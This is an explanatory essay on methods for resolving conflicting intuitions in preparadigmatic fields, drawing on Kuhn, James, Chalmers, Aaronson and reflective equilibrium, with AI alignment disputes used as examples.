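# Methods for working through conflicting intuitions in preparadigmatic research

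## What conflicting intuitions are and why unsettled fields have so many

Researchers often judge that a claim is true before they can give an argument for it, and philosophers call such judgments intuitions. When two researchers in a mature science have contradictory intuitions, an experiment or proof that both accept usually settles the matter. In a young field, researchers may not agree on which experiment would settle it, and the conflict can outlast their careers. Philosophers, psychologists and scientists have developed several procedures for dealing with such conflicts. Depending on the procedure, researchers may conclude that one intuition is mistaken or that the two were compatible all along.

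*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) gives the example of an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes, because a helium atom behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the properties of a gas by the motion of its particles. The physicist said no, because a helium atom does not show the spectrum of light typical of molecules. Their answers conflict because they are opposite answers to what looks like a single question. If both scientists mean the same thing by "molecule", at most one of them is right. If the chemist had instead said that helium was fascinating and the physicist that it was dull, their outlooks would differ but not conflict, since both reports could be true.

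### Intuitions, guesses and trained recognition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) describes an intuition as a mental state in which a proposition seems true. Its examples include the claims that a square cannot have five sides and that torturing a sentient being for fun is wrong. Paradoxes count against the philosopher David Lewis's view that intuitions are simply opinions. A paradox is a set of claims that each seem true but cannot all be true. Someone who works out which claim is false stops believing it, but it often still seems true, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Because an intuition can persist despite a good argument against it, its persistence is no sign that the argument failed.

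That entry covers only the intuitions philosophers rely on. Discussing research disputes requires a wider definition, in which an intuition is a judgment that seems true to someone before, or apart from, any argument they can state. It may be about an unproved theorem or a machine that hasn't been built.

A guess differs from an intuition because it doesn't seem true to the person making it. Someone who has to call a coin toss says heads but would as readily have said tails. A prejudice does seem true to the person who has it, so that feeling can't distinguish it from an intuition. They differ in how the person treats contrary evidence. A prejudiced person decides before looking at the case and doesn't let the evidence change their mind, which can be very hard to notice in oneself.

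Many psychologists also call trained recognition intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein report Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. By one estimate they cite, a chess master acquires 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which takes about a decade of serious play. They also describe neonatal intensive care nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but interviewers drew out the cues by going through particular incidents with them. Some of those cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

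A nurse's judgment of this kind fits the wide definition because the nurse makes it before being able to state an argument for it. But the nurse has also seen many infants, and blood tests have shown which judgments were right. A natural philosopher of 1650 with firm views on the nature of light had no such feedback, and neither does a researcher today with firm views on machines far more capable than any that exist. Kahneman and Klein argue that a professional's intuition should be trusted only if the professional has had the chance to learn from a predictable environment, and they warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

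### Kuhn's account of the preparadigmatic stage

A paradigm is the set of problems, methods and standards of success that researchers in a mature field share. Kuhn traced it to a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that was impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and left them plenty of problems to solve. Because researchers then learn the field from the same achievement, they seldom disagree about fundamentals. A field is preparadigmatic while rival schools still disagree about its problems, methods and standards.

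Optics before Newton is Kuhn's main example. One school took light to be particles that bodies give off. Another held that light was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and a third combined the medium with something the eye sends out. Each school treated the phenomena its theory explained best as central, and either patched the theory to cover the rest or left them for later. Writers on optics shared no set of methods they had to use or phenomena they had to explain, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and used the resulting book to argue with other schools as much as to explain nature.

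Experimenters studying electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century also disagreed about which effects were basic, even though most of them read one another's work. Some took attraction and friction as basic and treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others started from conduction and pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through bodies, but they had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

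Kuhn argues that young fields produce so many opposed convictions because, without a paradigm, every fact that might bear on the subject looks about equally relevant. Researchers need some prior belief to choose among the facts, and they take it from metaphysics, another science or personal accident. The choice then shapes what they see. For example, almost none of the early histories of electricity mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after flying to it. The bounce seemed mechanical to the historians, so they left out one of the most informative facts they had.

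The same circumstances also remove the usual ways of settling disagreements. An experiment can decide between two people only if both accept that it measures the thing in dispute, and that acceptance normally comes from shared theory. In a twentieth-century example from Kuhn, physicists recorded peaks in the scattering of electrons that at first had no apparent significance. The peaks became measurements of an electron's wavelength only after a theory had predicted that moving matter behaves like a wave and experimenters had redesigned the apparatus accordingly. Preparadigmatic researchers also lack agreed standards of proof. Kuhn observes that they argue often and deeply about legitimate methods, but that these arguments do more to define schools than to produce agreement. He writes that rival camps in a scientific revolution, who disagree about what is a problem and what is a solution,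 will "talk through each other" because each camp roughly meets its own criteria and falls short of its opponent's. This applies to early schools too, since they disagree about the same things.

Debates about standards return in mature sciences during revolutions, as they did in physics when quantum mechanics replaced Newtonian mechanics. A young field can therefore learn from conflicts in established physics, although the physicists agreed on far more than researchers in a young field do.

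In Kuhn's history, this stage ends when one school wins, not through negotiation. Several electricians who believed in the electrical fluid had the idea of bottling it, and in the mid-1740s at least two investigators independently produced the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar became the most effective argument for his version of the fluid theory. The theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Franklin's followers kept using it despite this known counterexample, and their research became faster and more precise than any done while the field was divided.

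Kuhn based his pattern on a modest number of histories, and he conceded that real transitions were seldom as sudden as he described them. In a postscript to the second edition of 1970, he also withdrew the suggestion that early schools have no paradigms. He now held that each school has its own, and that the nature of the paradigm changes when a field matures, so that it identifies puzzles a capable researcher can count on solving.

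### Whether AI alignment fits the label

AI alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want. Many of its researchers call the field preparadigmatic, but they draw different advice from the word. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on optics before Newton and applies it to alignment. Wentworth says that researchers share no "frames", or ways of setting up the problem, so anyone who joins must expect to put a lot of effort into explaining their own.

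Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks this advice misreads Kuhn. Kwa argues that a paradigm takes hold when somebody produces research that people in every school recognise as impressive, not when schools exchange frames and converge on some average of them. Kwa's advice is that researchers find out which problems the other schools consider important and solve one of them in their own way.

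The history of electricity supports Kwa's view, since Franklin won adherents by explaining the Leyden jar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives a similar account of the general pattern, in which one school solves problems that the competing schools share, and its success draws their members away. But this can happen only if the schools have some problems in common and can tell when somebody has solved one.

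Adam Shimi doubts that alignment researchers can count on the second. Shimi compares their task to curing a disease that has not yet appeared, because the systems that worry them most do not exist and nobody can try a remedy on them. They have to borrow ways of producing knowledge from wherever they can, including philosophy and theoretical computer science. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay that builds on Shimi's work, explains why this could make consensus harder to reach. Rival scientific theories usually predict different results for some experiment that people can run, but rival approaches to alignment may differ only over systems that nobody can test yet. The first real test might also allow no second attempt.

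The essay places researchers along a range of optimism. The most optimistic think that a method which aligns present systems will also align much more capable ones, in which case alignment is an ordinary science and agreement should come with time. The most pessimistic think that success on present systems is no evidence about later ones. The essay calls this difference perhaps the biggest barrier to common foundations. It recommends deliberate work on the assumptions beneath each approach, which is closer to Wentworth's advice than to Kwa's.

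Part of the difficulty has since eased. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures including compliance with the written specification of their intended behaviour. The comparison with an absent disease leaves out that alignment researchers now have something to measure. Yet the essay judges the improvement too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capability, and it presents the whole assessment as a set of intuitions. Informed people still have different intuitions about how far results on one generation of systems carry over to much stronger ones.

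Some researchers reject the comparison with Kuhn's sciences for another reason. They point out that alignment aims to build something, and that its practitioners agree about the goal far more than early students of light agreed about what an explanation should achieve. On this view, the Apollo programme is a better model than optics. The point about goals is fair, but engineers who agree on what to build can still disagree about what evidence would show that it is safe before it is switched on. In that respect, alignment does resemble a preparadigmatic field.

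### How a conflict can end

A conflict between two intuitions has four possible outcomes, one of which is to leave it open.

Researchers may conclude that one intuition is right and the other mistaken. Most electricians sided with Franklin's theory. Jean-Antoine Nollet, the most influential electrician in continental Europe in the mid-eighteenth century, held out against it. By Franklin's account, Nollet lived to see only himself and one disciple still holding his view.

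When two intuitions conflict, researchers may revise both. Eighteenth-century physicists thought light was made of particles, and nineteenth-century physicists thought it was a wave. Physicists now describe it as photons, which have some characteristics of each but match neither older picture.

Researchers may dissolve a conflict by showing that the intuitions do not compete or that the question rests on a mistake, and by explaining why each intuition seemed right. For example, a chemist and a physicist disagreed about whether a helium atom is a molecule because they applied different tests, both sensible. Dissolving a conflict can be riskier when it depends on what experiments can show. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed that electricity consists of two fluids, where Franklin had assumed one. Electricians stayed divided for many years, but they soon concluded that the two versions were equivalent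 because no experiment could distinguish them, and both camps went on using Franklin's results. This inference was convenient but risky, since a better instrument might have made such an experiment possible. Dissolving a conflict is tempting because nobody has to admit a mistake, so researchers should test a proposed dissolution before accepting it.

Researchers may also keep both intuitions and wait. In the first half of the nineteenth century, chemists relied on laws of chemical proportion that they had come to share through John Dalton's atomic theory, but they disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist. They could leave the question open because their daily work did not depend on the answer. Waiting is harder when somebody must act on one intuition or the other.

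### Credence and likelihood ratio

A researcher who waits to decide can still say which way they lean and how strongly by giving a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Evidence should change a credence by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

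Take the claim that a certain training method will keep working on AI systems much more capable than today's. An optimist has a credence of 0.8 in it and a pessimist 0.2. Expressed as odds, that is 4 to 1 in favour for the optimist and 1 to 4 for the pessimist. The method then succeeds on a new, somewhat larger model. Suppose both think that this success had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

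odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The optimist's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a credence of 12/13, or about 0.92. The pessimist's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43. Two more successes with the same likelihood ratio would bring the pessimist to 27:4, or about 0.87, and the optimist to about 0.99, assuming the results are independent given the truth or falsity of the claim. Their credences converge because they agree on how strongly each result supports the claim.

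Now suppose the pessimist thinks that even if the claim is false, the method would work on a somewhat larger model and fail only on much larger ones. The pessimist then gives the success a probability of 0.9 whether the claim is true or false. The ratio is 1, so the pessimist's credence stays at 0.2 however many such successes there are, while the optimist, who still uses a ratio of 3, moves towards certainty. Neither has made an arithmetic error. They now disagree about the ratio, and a preparadigmatic field has no agreed way to set it.

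## Checking whether the two intuitions really conflict

Researchers should check whether two intuitions could both be right before asking which one is. They can usually do this by talking, without collecting new data, so it takes the least effort of any step and naturally comes first. If the intuitions are compatible, researchers cannot use evidence to choose between them.

### Three kinds of unreal conflict

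Two people may use the same word differently. A well-known example comes from Lecture II of *Pragmatism* (1907), by the philosopher William James. James returned to a camping party and found everyone arguing about a squirrel on a tree trunk. A man walks round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast in the same direction and always keeps the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, and the squirrel is on the tree, but does he go round the squirrel? The party was evenly split, and each side wanted James to break the tie.

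James told the campers that the answer depended on what they meant by "going round". In one sense, the man goes round the squirrel, because he is north of it, then east, south and west of it. In another sense, going round an animal means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. The man never does this, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The campers agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved, and disagreed only about what "going round" meant.

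Two people may also mean the same thing by their words but have different conditions in mind. Someone who judges that heavy things fall faster than light ones may be picturing a stone and a feather in air, while someone who denies it may be picturing them in a vacuum. Each is right about the case they picture. An optimist and a pessimist about an alignment method could likewise both be right if the optimist is thinking of next year's models and the pessimist of machines far more capable than any human. They can find out by adding the missing condition to each claim and seeing whether they still disagree.

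Some disagreements can be described either as a difference in meaning or as an unstated condition. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives the example of two people who disagree about whether Michael Jordan is tall because one is comparing him with academics and the other with basketball players. Chalmers counts this as a dispute about what "tall" means in the conversation. One could equally say that the speakers left out a condition, but either way they need to state whom they are comparing him with.

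Finally, both sides may accept a false presupposition. Astronomers once disagreed about whether the Earth or the Sun was at the centre of the universe, and both camps assumed that the universe has a centre, which modern cosmologists deny. Giving up that assumption would not have ended the argument, because the astronomers also disagreed about whether the Earth moves round the Sun, and Copernicus was right that it does. Researchers who find a false presupposition should therefore check what else the two sides disagree about. Physicists gave up the presupposition of absolute simultaneity after Einstein rejected it, and some mathematicians suspect that the dispute over the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, also rests on a false presupposition.

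Philosophers of the early twentieth century suspected that many of their problems were unreal in one of these ways. Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, tried to dissolve the mind-body problem and the problem of whether an external world exists, as Chalmers recounts in *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap distinguished questions within a "framework", a way of speaking with its own rules for testing claims, from questions about the framework as a whole. For example, "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is a question within the framework of numbers, which we can answer using the rules of arithmetic. But if a philosopher asks whether numbers exist at all, and means it as a question about the framework, there are no such rules for answering it.

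Carnap treated the debate over the reality of the physical world in the same way. Realists said it was real, idealists denied this, and Carnap thought neither could win because the question was "framed in a wrong way". In science, calling a thing real means it has a place within the framework, so the word has no clear meaning when applied to the whole framework. People can still make a practical choice about whether to use the framework's language, based on how simple and fruitful it is. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), traced philosophical problems to people losing sight of how they ordinarily use words, and he wanted a clarity that would make the problems disappear completely.

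### Banning the disputed word

James could immediately name the two senses of "going round", but often nobody can, because people use most words without being able to define them. In *Moby-Dick*, for example, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. He and the biologist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales even if neither had a definition of "fish" ready. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that does not rely on definitions, called the method of elimination.

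Suppose two people disagree about a sentence S, and someone suspects that a term T is causing the disagreement. They can look for a sentence S′ that doesn't use T, that they also disagree about, and that is part of their dispute over S. If they find one, their disagreement is about more than words, and they can argue about S′ instead. If they can't, the original dispute was probably wholly verbal.

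Roughly, Chalmers counts S′ as "part of" the dispute over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead the two people, if reasonable, to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. Their agreement on S must not depend on a view about the word T itself. For example, two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet might also disagree about whether scientists should use words in whatever way is most useful to science. Resolving the second disagreement might resolve the first, but only by settling how to use "planet", so it doesn't count as part of the dispute about Pluto.

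The test works well on simple cases. People who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. James's campers have nothing left to argue about once they stop saying "going round". Now take two researchers who disagree about whether a language model "has goals". Without that phrase, one might predict that the model will find another route to the same result if somebody blocks the first, and the other that it will give up. This gives them an S′ they can investigate. If they make the same predictions in every case and agree about what happens inside the model, they probably disagree only about the word "goals".

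If S′ contains another suspect word, the two people ban that word too and repeat the procedure. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing X with numbered terms. For example, one philosopher might say freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another might say it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They call these freedom₁ and freedom₂ and ask what they still disagree about. If one thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂ and the other thinks freedom₁ is enough, they have a real dispute. If they agree about how valuable each kind of freedom is and how much responsibility goes with it, they were arguing over which kind should be called freedom.

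Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing. Two philosophers may disagree about free will because they disagree about responsibility, while another two may use the same sentences and disagree only about the term. Nobody can therefore declare the problem of free will verbal for everyone who argues about it. Chalmers also notes that agreement can be verbal. Two researchers who both accept that "the model understands the question" may mean different things by "understands" and disagree about what the model will do next, so a research group should sometimes ban a word even when everyone is happy with it.

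#### Where the vocabulary runs out

People can still disagree after they have banned every word that could express their disagreement. Suppose that a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. They ban "right" and find themselves disagreeing about what people ought to do. When they ban "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree about all the remaining facts and be unable to state any dispute. Chalmers thinks they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no simpler terms could clarify a dispute about it, so he doesn't conclude that their moral disagreement was verbal. He gives "conscious", as in "Mice are conscious", as another likely example.

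Chalmers thinks people can rarely claim plausibly that a concept is bedrock. Two people who agree on every other fact about a vehicle but not on whether it is a car are surely arguing about a word. But the method does not show which concepts are bedrock. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no real question about its consciousness is left, and Chalmers disagrees. When they ban "conscious" and cannot restate their dispute, Dennett can take this as evidence that the dispute was empty, and Chalmers can take it as evidence that the dispute was basic. The method is therefore most useful for ordinary technical terms, and on the deepest disagreements it may leave the two sides with the same conflict of intuitions.

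It may also miss some verbal disputes. Vermeulen (2018) argues in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, do not cover every case.

### Explaining why the question feels open

A person can accept that a dispute is verbal and still feel that it has an answer. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, argues that the work is unfinished while that feeling remains. He starts from the question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, meaning vibrations in the air, and another says no, meaning an experience of hearing. Both expect to observe the same things. Yudkowsky agrees that their argument is pointless, but wants to know why two sensible people had it.

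To explain this, Yudkowsky imagines a simple network in the mind. Units around the edge stand for particular properties, such as whether the air vibrated and whether anyone heard. A central unit stands for the category "sound" and serves as a shortcut for guessing some properties from others. Once every property has a value, the central unit has nothing left to predict. But it may still be neither on nor off, and he says the person experiences this as an unanswered question. He means the network as a metaphor and grants that the brain is far more complicated.

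The same analysis applies to James's squirrel. When someone walks round a house or a sleeping dog, they pass through all four points of the compass and also past its front, sides and back. Because the two descriptions almost always apply together, people can manage with one idea of "going round". In the squirrel's case only the first is true, and people who expect both to hold keep asking which one really counts as going round. This explains why both answers seemed obvious to James's campers.

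Yudkowsky asks for a step-by-step account of how a mistake arises, in terms that are not themselves confusing. He warns against settling for a story about why the mistake might be useful. For example, the claim that early humans who believed in free will were more optimistic and left more descendants, even if true, would not explain what happens in a person's head when they feel free to choose.

Yudkowsky proposes dissatisfaction as a warning sign. If people still feel that a question is unanswered, or that they were talked out of it too quickly, they have not dissolved it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because some illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer lines, survive a complete explanation. However, people who have measured the lines no longer wonder which is longer. A fairer standard is that the question should stop seeming worth asking, even though the intuition may persist. Feeling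 satisfied is also weak evidence that a question has been dissolved. Yudkowsky observes that a triumphant refutation of the other side can be so pleasing that nobody notices how little it explains.

### Replacing the question with one that has an answer

Sometimes nobody can state the disagreement in plainer words or explain it away. For such a question, Q, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) substituting a scientific or mathematical question, Q′, that covers part of what people wanted to know. He argues that progress on old philosophical problems has almost always come this way, and his examples include the use of calculus to understand infinite series.

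Aaronson sets two conditions for a good Q′. It should capture enough of Q that an answer to Q′ would be hard to ignore in later discussions of Q. It should also be precise enough for people to see what progress would look like, such as which experiment to run or which theorem to prove.

His model is Alan Turing's 1950 paper. Turing judged the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, so he asked instead whether a digital computer could do well in an imitation game, where it tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Turing did not claim that the two questions were the same, and he expected people to disagree about whether the swap was a good one.

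Language models can now pass for human in short typed conversations, and people still argue about whether they think. Aaronson allowed for this when he wrote that philosophers might debate the relation between Q and Q′ for centuries after somebody had answered Q′. But answering Q′ has changed the debate. Aaronson noticed that people who said a machine could pass Turing's test without being conscious often defended this by naming something it could never do, such as write love poetry. Models now write love poetry, so anyone who relied on that argument needs a different one.

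Aaronson does the same with free will. His Q′ is how accurately an outside observer could ever predict a person's choices without breaking the laws of physics or destroying the person's brain. He is interested only in unpredictability so strong that nobody can reliably give even the probabilities. Radioactive decay does not qualify, because physicists can calculate the odds even though nobody can say when a particular atom will decay.

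Many people tell Aaronson that predictability has nothing to do with free will. Some would call their choices free even if a computer had predicted all of them days in advance, as long as they had made the choices themselves. For these people, an answer to his Q′ would not resolve the original conflict. Aaronson accepts that unpredictability is not the same as free will, and claims only that the two are related.

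Chalmers's S′ is therefore different from Aaronson's Q′. The two sides already disagree about S′, and settling it should help settle the original dispute. A researcher may invent Q′ from scratch, and answering it may leave the original dispute unresolved. Replacing a question is a good way to restart progress in a stuck field, but it does not by itself show that the original intuitions were compatible.

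### Tests of a successful dissolution

Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. So if people mistake a substantive dispute for a verbal one, they stop working on a real problem. The cases above suggest four tests that a proposed dissolution should pass.

An explanation of the apparent conflict should show why each intuition seemed right to the people who had it. If it explains only one intuition, it is usually an argument for the other. For example, someone who explains why people feel free, but treats the case against free will as too obvious to need explaining, has sided against free will.

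A dissolution should also identify where each intuition fails. Otherwise it is probably just a way of calling everyone right. The claim that heavy things fall faster fails in a vacuum, and the claim that they don't fails for stones and feathers in air. The camper who says that the man goes round the squirrel would be wrong to infer that the man must at some point see its back, and the camper who denies it would be wrong to infer that the man stays on one side of it.

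Both sides should accept a proposed dissolution. James reports that his answer satisfied most of the campers, but that one or two of the most heated called it an evasion and said they meant plain English "round". Chalmers's reply to people like them is that a linguist could investigate which sense the ordinary English word has, but the answer would tell nobody anything new about the man or the squirrel. A few holdouts therefore do not refute a dissolution, but its author should ask them what it leaves out, because they may be able to name something. Universal acceptance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because dissolutions are so tempting.

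Lastly, no practical choice should remain undecided. Chalmers recommends asking what depends on a dispute's outcome, and in the squirrel case nothing does. But suppose two researchers have argued about whether a model is "aligned" and have agreed that they meant different things by the word. If one would still release the model and the other would not, they disagree about something, perhaps the chance of harm or how much harm is acceptable. They should find out what it is before they treat the dispute as resolved.

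### How a dissolution goes wrong

A common failure is to rename the problem. A philosopher who bans "conscious" and then asks whether mice "have experiences" has only substituted a near-synonym. A replacement can also be clear but about something else. Georg Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, imagines a theorist who defines a democracy as any society whose government acts in the people's best interest. This might be a good account of beneficial government, but it drops the conviction that in a democracy the people take some part in political decisions. Brun allows theorists to give up such convictions if they explain why they gave up each one, and a researcher who proposes a Q′ could follow the same rule.

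Another failure is to split the difference. A compromise would be obviously wrong in James's squirrel example, but researchers do offer them on harder questions. If one person has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and another has 0.2, settling on 0.5 explains neither intuition and gives no reason to think the truth lies in between.

Trying to respect every intuition can even lead to inconsistency. Aaronson adapts an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an experimenter tosses a fair coin while a patient is unconscious. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes a thousand copies of the patient, and each wakes in an identical white room. If it lands tails, only the original patient wakes, also in a white room. Many people judge that on waking the patient should have a credence of 1/2 in heads, since the coin was fair. In a second version, only one of the thousand rooms is white after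 heads, and the other 999 are blue. The patient wakes in a white room. Many people still say 1/2, because they find it absurd that the patient should be nearly certain of either result.

These judgments look as if they belong together, but they cannot both be right. Suppose that after heads the patient is equally likely to be any of the thousand. The probability of waking in a white room is then 1/1000 given heads and 1 given tails, so seeing white walls has a likelihood ratio of 1/1000 for heads. If the odds were 1:1 before the patient saw the colour, as the first judgment implies, then

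1:1 × 1/1000 = 1:1000

and the patient should be almost sure of tails. To end up with even odds in the second case, the patient would have to start at 1000:1 in favour of heads, which contradicts the first judgment. Anyone who accepts the assumption of equal likelihood has to give up at least one of the two intuitions. Checking whether intuitions conflict can therefore reveal a conflict that nobody had noticed.

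### Disputes over which concept to use

Treating a conflict as merely verbal can also hide a real dispute over which concept people ought to use. Two people may know they use a word differently, and each may think the other uses it badly. Telling them that they mean different things does not help, because they are arguing about which meaning to use.

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call such an exchange a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker appears to be using a word to describe something but is actually arguing for a view about how people should use it. Plunkett and Sundell point out that people can use a word in different senses and still genuinely disagree about which sense it should have. They therefore reject an inference philosophers had often made, that two people who genuinely disagree must mean the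 same thing by their words.

*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023) gives examples such as arguments about whether an office is cold and whether waterboarding is torture. Two colleagues who have read the same thermometer may still argue about whether the office is "cold", because the answer may decide whether anyone turns up the heating. A community that counts an act as torture will probably judge it more harshly and may punish it. Plunkett and Sundell separate these cases from disputes about how people actually use a word, which a dictionary or a survey could settle.

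Chalmers accepts that questions about what a word ought to mean can be substantive, and thinks the argument over Pluto is best understood this way. But his method bans the disputed word and looks for a disagreement that remains without it, and disagreements about how to use the word don't count. A group that follows the method mechanically could therefore call such a dispute wholly verbal and leave an important choice unmade. After applying the method, the group should ask separately which concept it needs and for what purpose.

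The opposite danger is treating every argument about values as an argument about words. Teresa Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* (2017), argues that negotiating the use of a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Two people who disagree about whether a policy is unjust may disagree about the policy rather than about how to use the word "unjust".

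Brun thinks people can argue over a concept without talking past each other as long as they agree on enough at the start. In a dispute about democracy, they might agree that Sweden is a democracy, that North Korea is not and that democracy requires voting. They don't need to share a single concept, and Brun argues that rival theorists often don't. Theorists of freedom, for example, disagree even about its basic structure. Brun is objecting to a popular view that comes from the philosopher John Rawls, which holds that people who defend rival theories of justice share a single concept of justice and interpret it differently.

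Carnap provides a test of sufficient agreement: two people are not talking past each other if each can correctly predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. This suits a preparadigmatic field, where researchers cannot yet define their main terms and may need to do much more research before they can. Two researchers could run the test in a few minutes by listing ten familiar systems and each writing down which ones the other would call "agents". If they often guess wrong, they should sort out the ambiguity before arguing further.

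If they guess well, they can discuss which concept would serve their research best. Brun again follows Carnap, who described how physicists replaced the everyday notions of warm and cold with temperature, which they could define exactly and measure. Whether a replacement is good depends on its purpose. Botanists have a technical definition of "berry" that excludes strawberries and blackberries, but everyone else still calls them berries. The two uses do not compete, because botanists and cooks use the word for different purposes. If two research groups find that they need "agent" for different purposes, each can keep its own concept and give it its own name.

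Groups with the same purpose have more to argue about, since one group's concept may serve that purpose better than another's. Even then, Brun does not promise that they will converge. Two careful theorists may start with the same judgments and aim but end up with different concepts, because they made different choices about what to give up when a judgment conflicted with the theory they were building.

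## Adjusting judgments and principles until they fit (reflective equilibrium)

When two intuitions really conflict, a researcher has to revise or give up at least one of them. Many philosophers use reflective equilibrium to decide which. They propose general principles that would explain their judgments about particular cases. Wherever a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise the one they are less willing to keep, until all their principles and judgments fit together. The name refers to both this method and the state they hope to reach. The method deals with conflicts within one person's views, and philosophers disagree about how much it helps when two people hold opposing views.

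### From rules of inference to principles of justice

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what could justify a rule of inference. His answer was that people test their rules and the inferences they accept against each other. They change a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change.

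For example, suppose someone's rule is that whatever has always happened will go on happening. They have woken up every morning so far, so by this rule they will never die, and they will probably want a better rule. Sometimes it makes more sense to give up the inference instead. A roulette player might think red is due after a long run of black, but on learning that the spins are independent, the player should sooner give up that inference than probability theory. Goodman admitted that justifying rules and inferences by each other is circular, but he thought the circle was a virtuous one.

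John Rawls brought the method into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave it its name. He wanted people to start from their "considered judgments", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sets out his conditions for these. The person should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and confident of the answer, and should not stand to gain from it. Considered judgments can be about particular cases or general principles. Rawls treated even the firmest of them, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, as only provisionally fixed.

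Rawls distinguished two versions of the method, and Norman Daniels developed the distinction in a 1979 paper. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match their starting judgments and changes those judgments only to smooth out irregularities. Someone who starts with prejudices is therefore likely to end with a more consistent set of them. In wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Any of these can give them a reason to abandon a starting judgment.

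A change in British law shows how facts from outside ethics can lead people to revise a principle. Courts once could not try a person twice for the same offence. Then DNA testing made it possible to show that someone acquitted years earlier was guilty. Many people found it intolerable to leave such cases closed, and lawmakers abandoned the strict rule. Manuel Cordes gives this example in a collection of papers introduced by Brun, Betz and Beisbart's *Reflective equilibrium* (2025).

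To stop people from counting the same support twice, Daniels required background theories to have support that is partly independent of the judgments that the principles explain. Suppose Maria is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice that says so. She then defends the principle with a background theory that nobody is responsible for their own choices. If she believes this theory only because of her conviction, it adds nothing to the case for her principle.

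Critics such as Peter Singer reply that wide equilibrium includes so many considerations that it is hardly a method. Whenever someone finds a fault in it, its defenders add the criticism to the list of things to consider. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts most of this charge but points out that the method still forbids anyone to declare a class of judgments justified, or to exclude one, before the process begins.

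### A model that a computer can run

For decades, people argued about reflective equilibrium without saying exactly what "fit" meant or how to choose between two ways of achieving it. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun replaced the metaphor of fit with a formal model.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences they accept. They cannot accept both a sentence and its negation, but their commitments may contradict each other in less obvious ways. They may also have no view on some sentences. A theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, called its principles. Its content is everything that follows from the principles, including the principles themselves.

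Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory on three aims. In the formulas below, n is the number of sentences on the list, not counting negations.

*Account* measures how well the theory agrees with the commitments:

A = 1 − (penalty / n)²

The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or leaves open, and 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which the person has no view. Because the total penalty is squared, a small misfit adds little and each further misfit adds more.

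*Systematicity* rewards a theory that derives a lot from a few principles:

S = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

A theory with a single principle therefore scores 1. An empty theory scores 0.

*Faithfulness* measures how far the person has kept the commitments they started with, C₀:

F = 1 − (number of starting commitments denied or dropped / n)²

New commitments cost nothing here, so a person can extend their views without being unfaithful to them.

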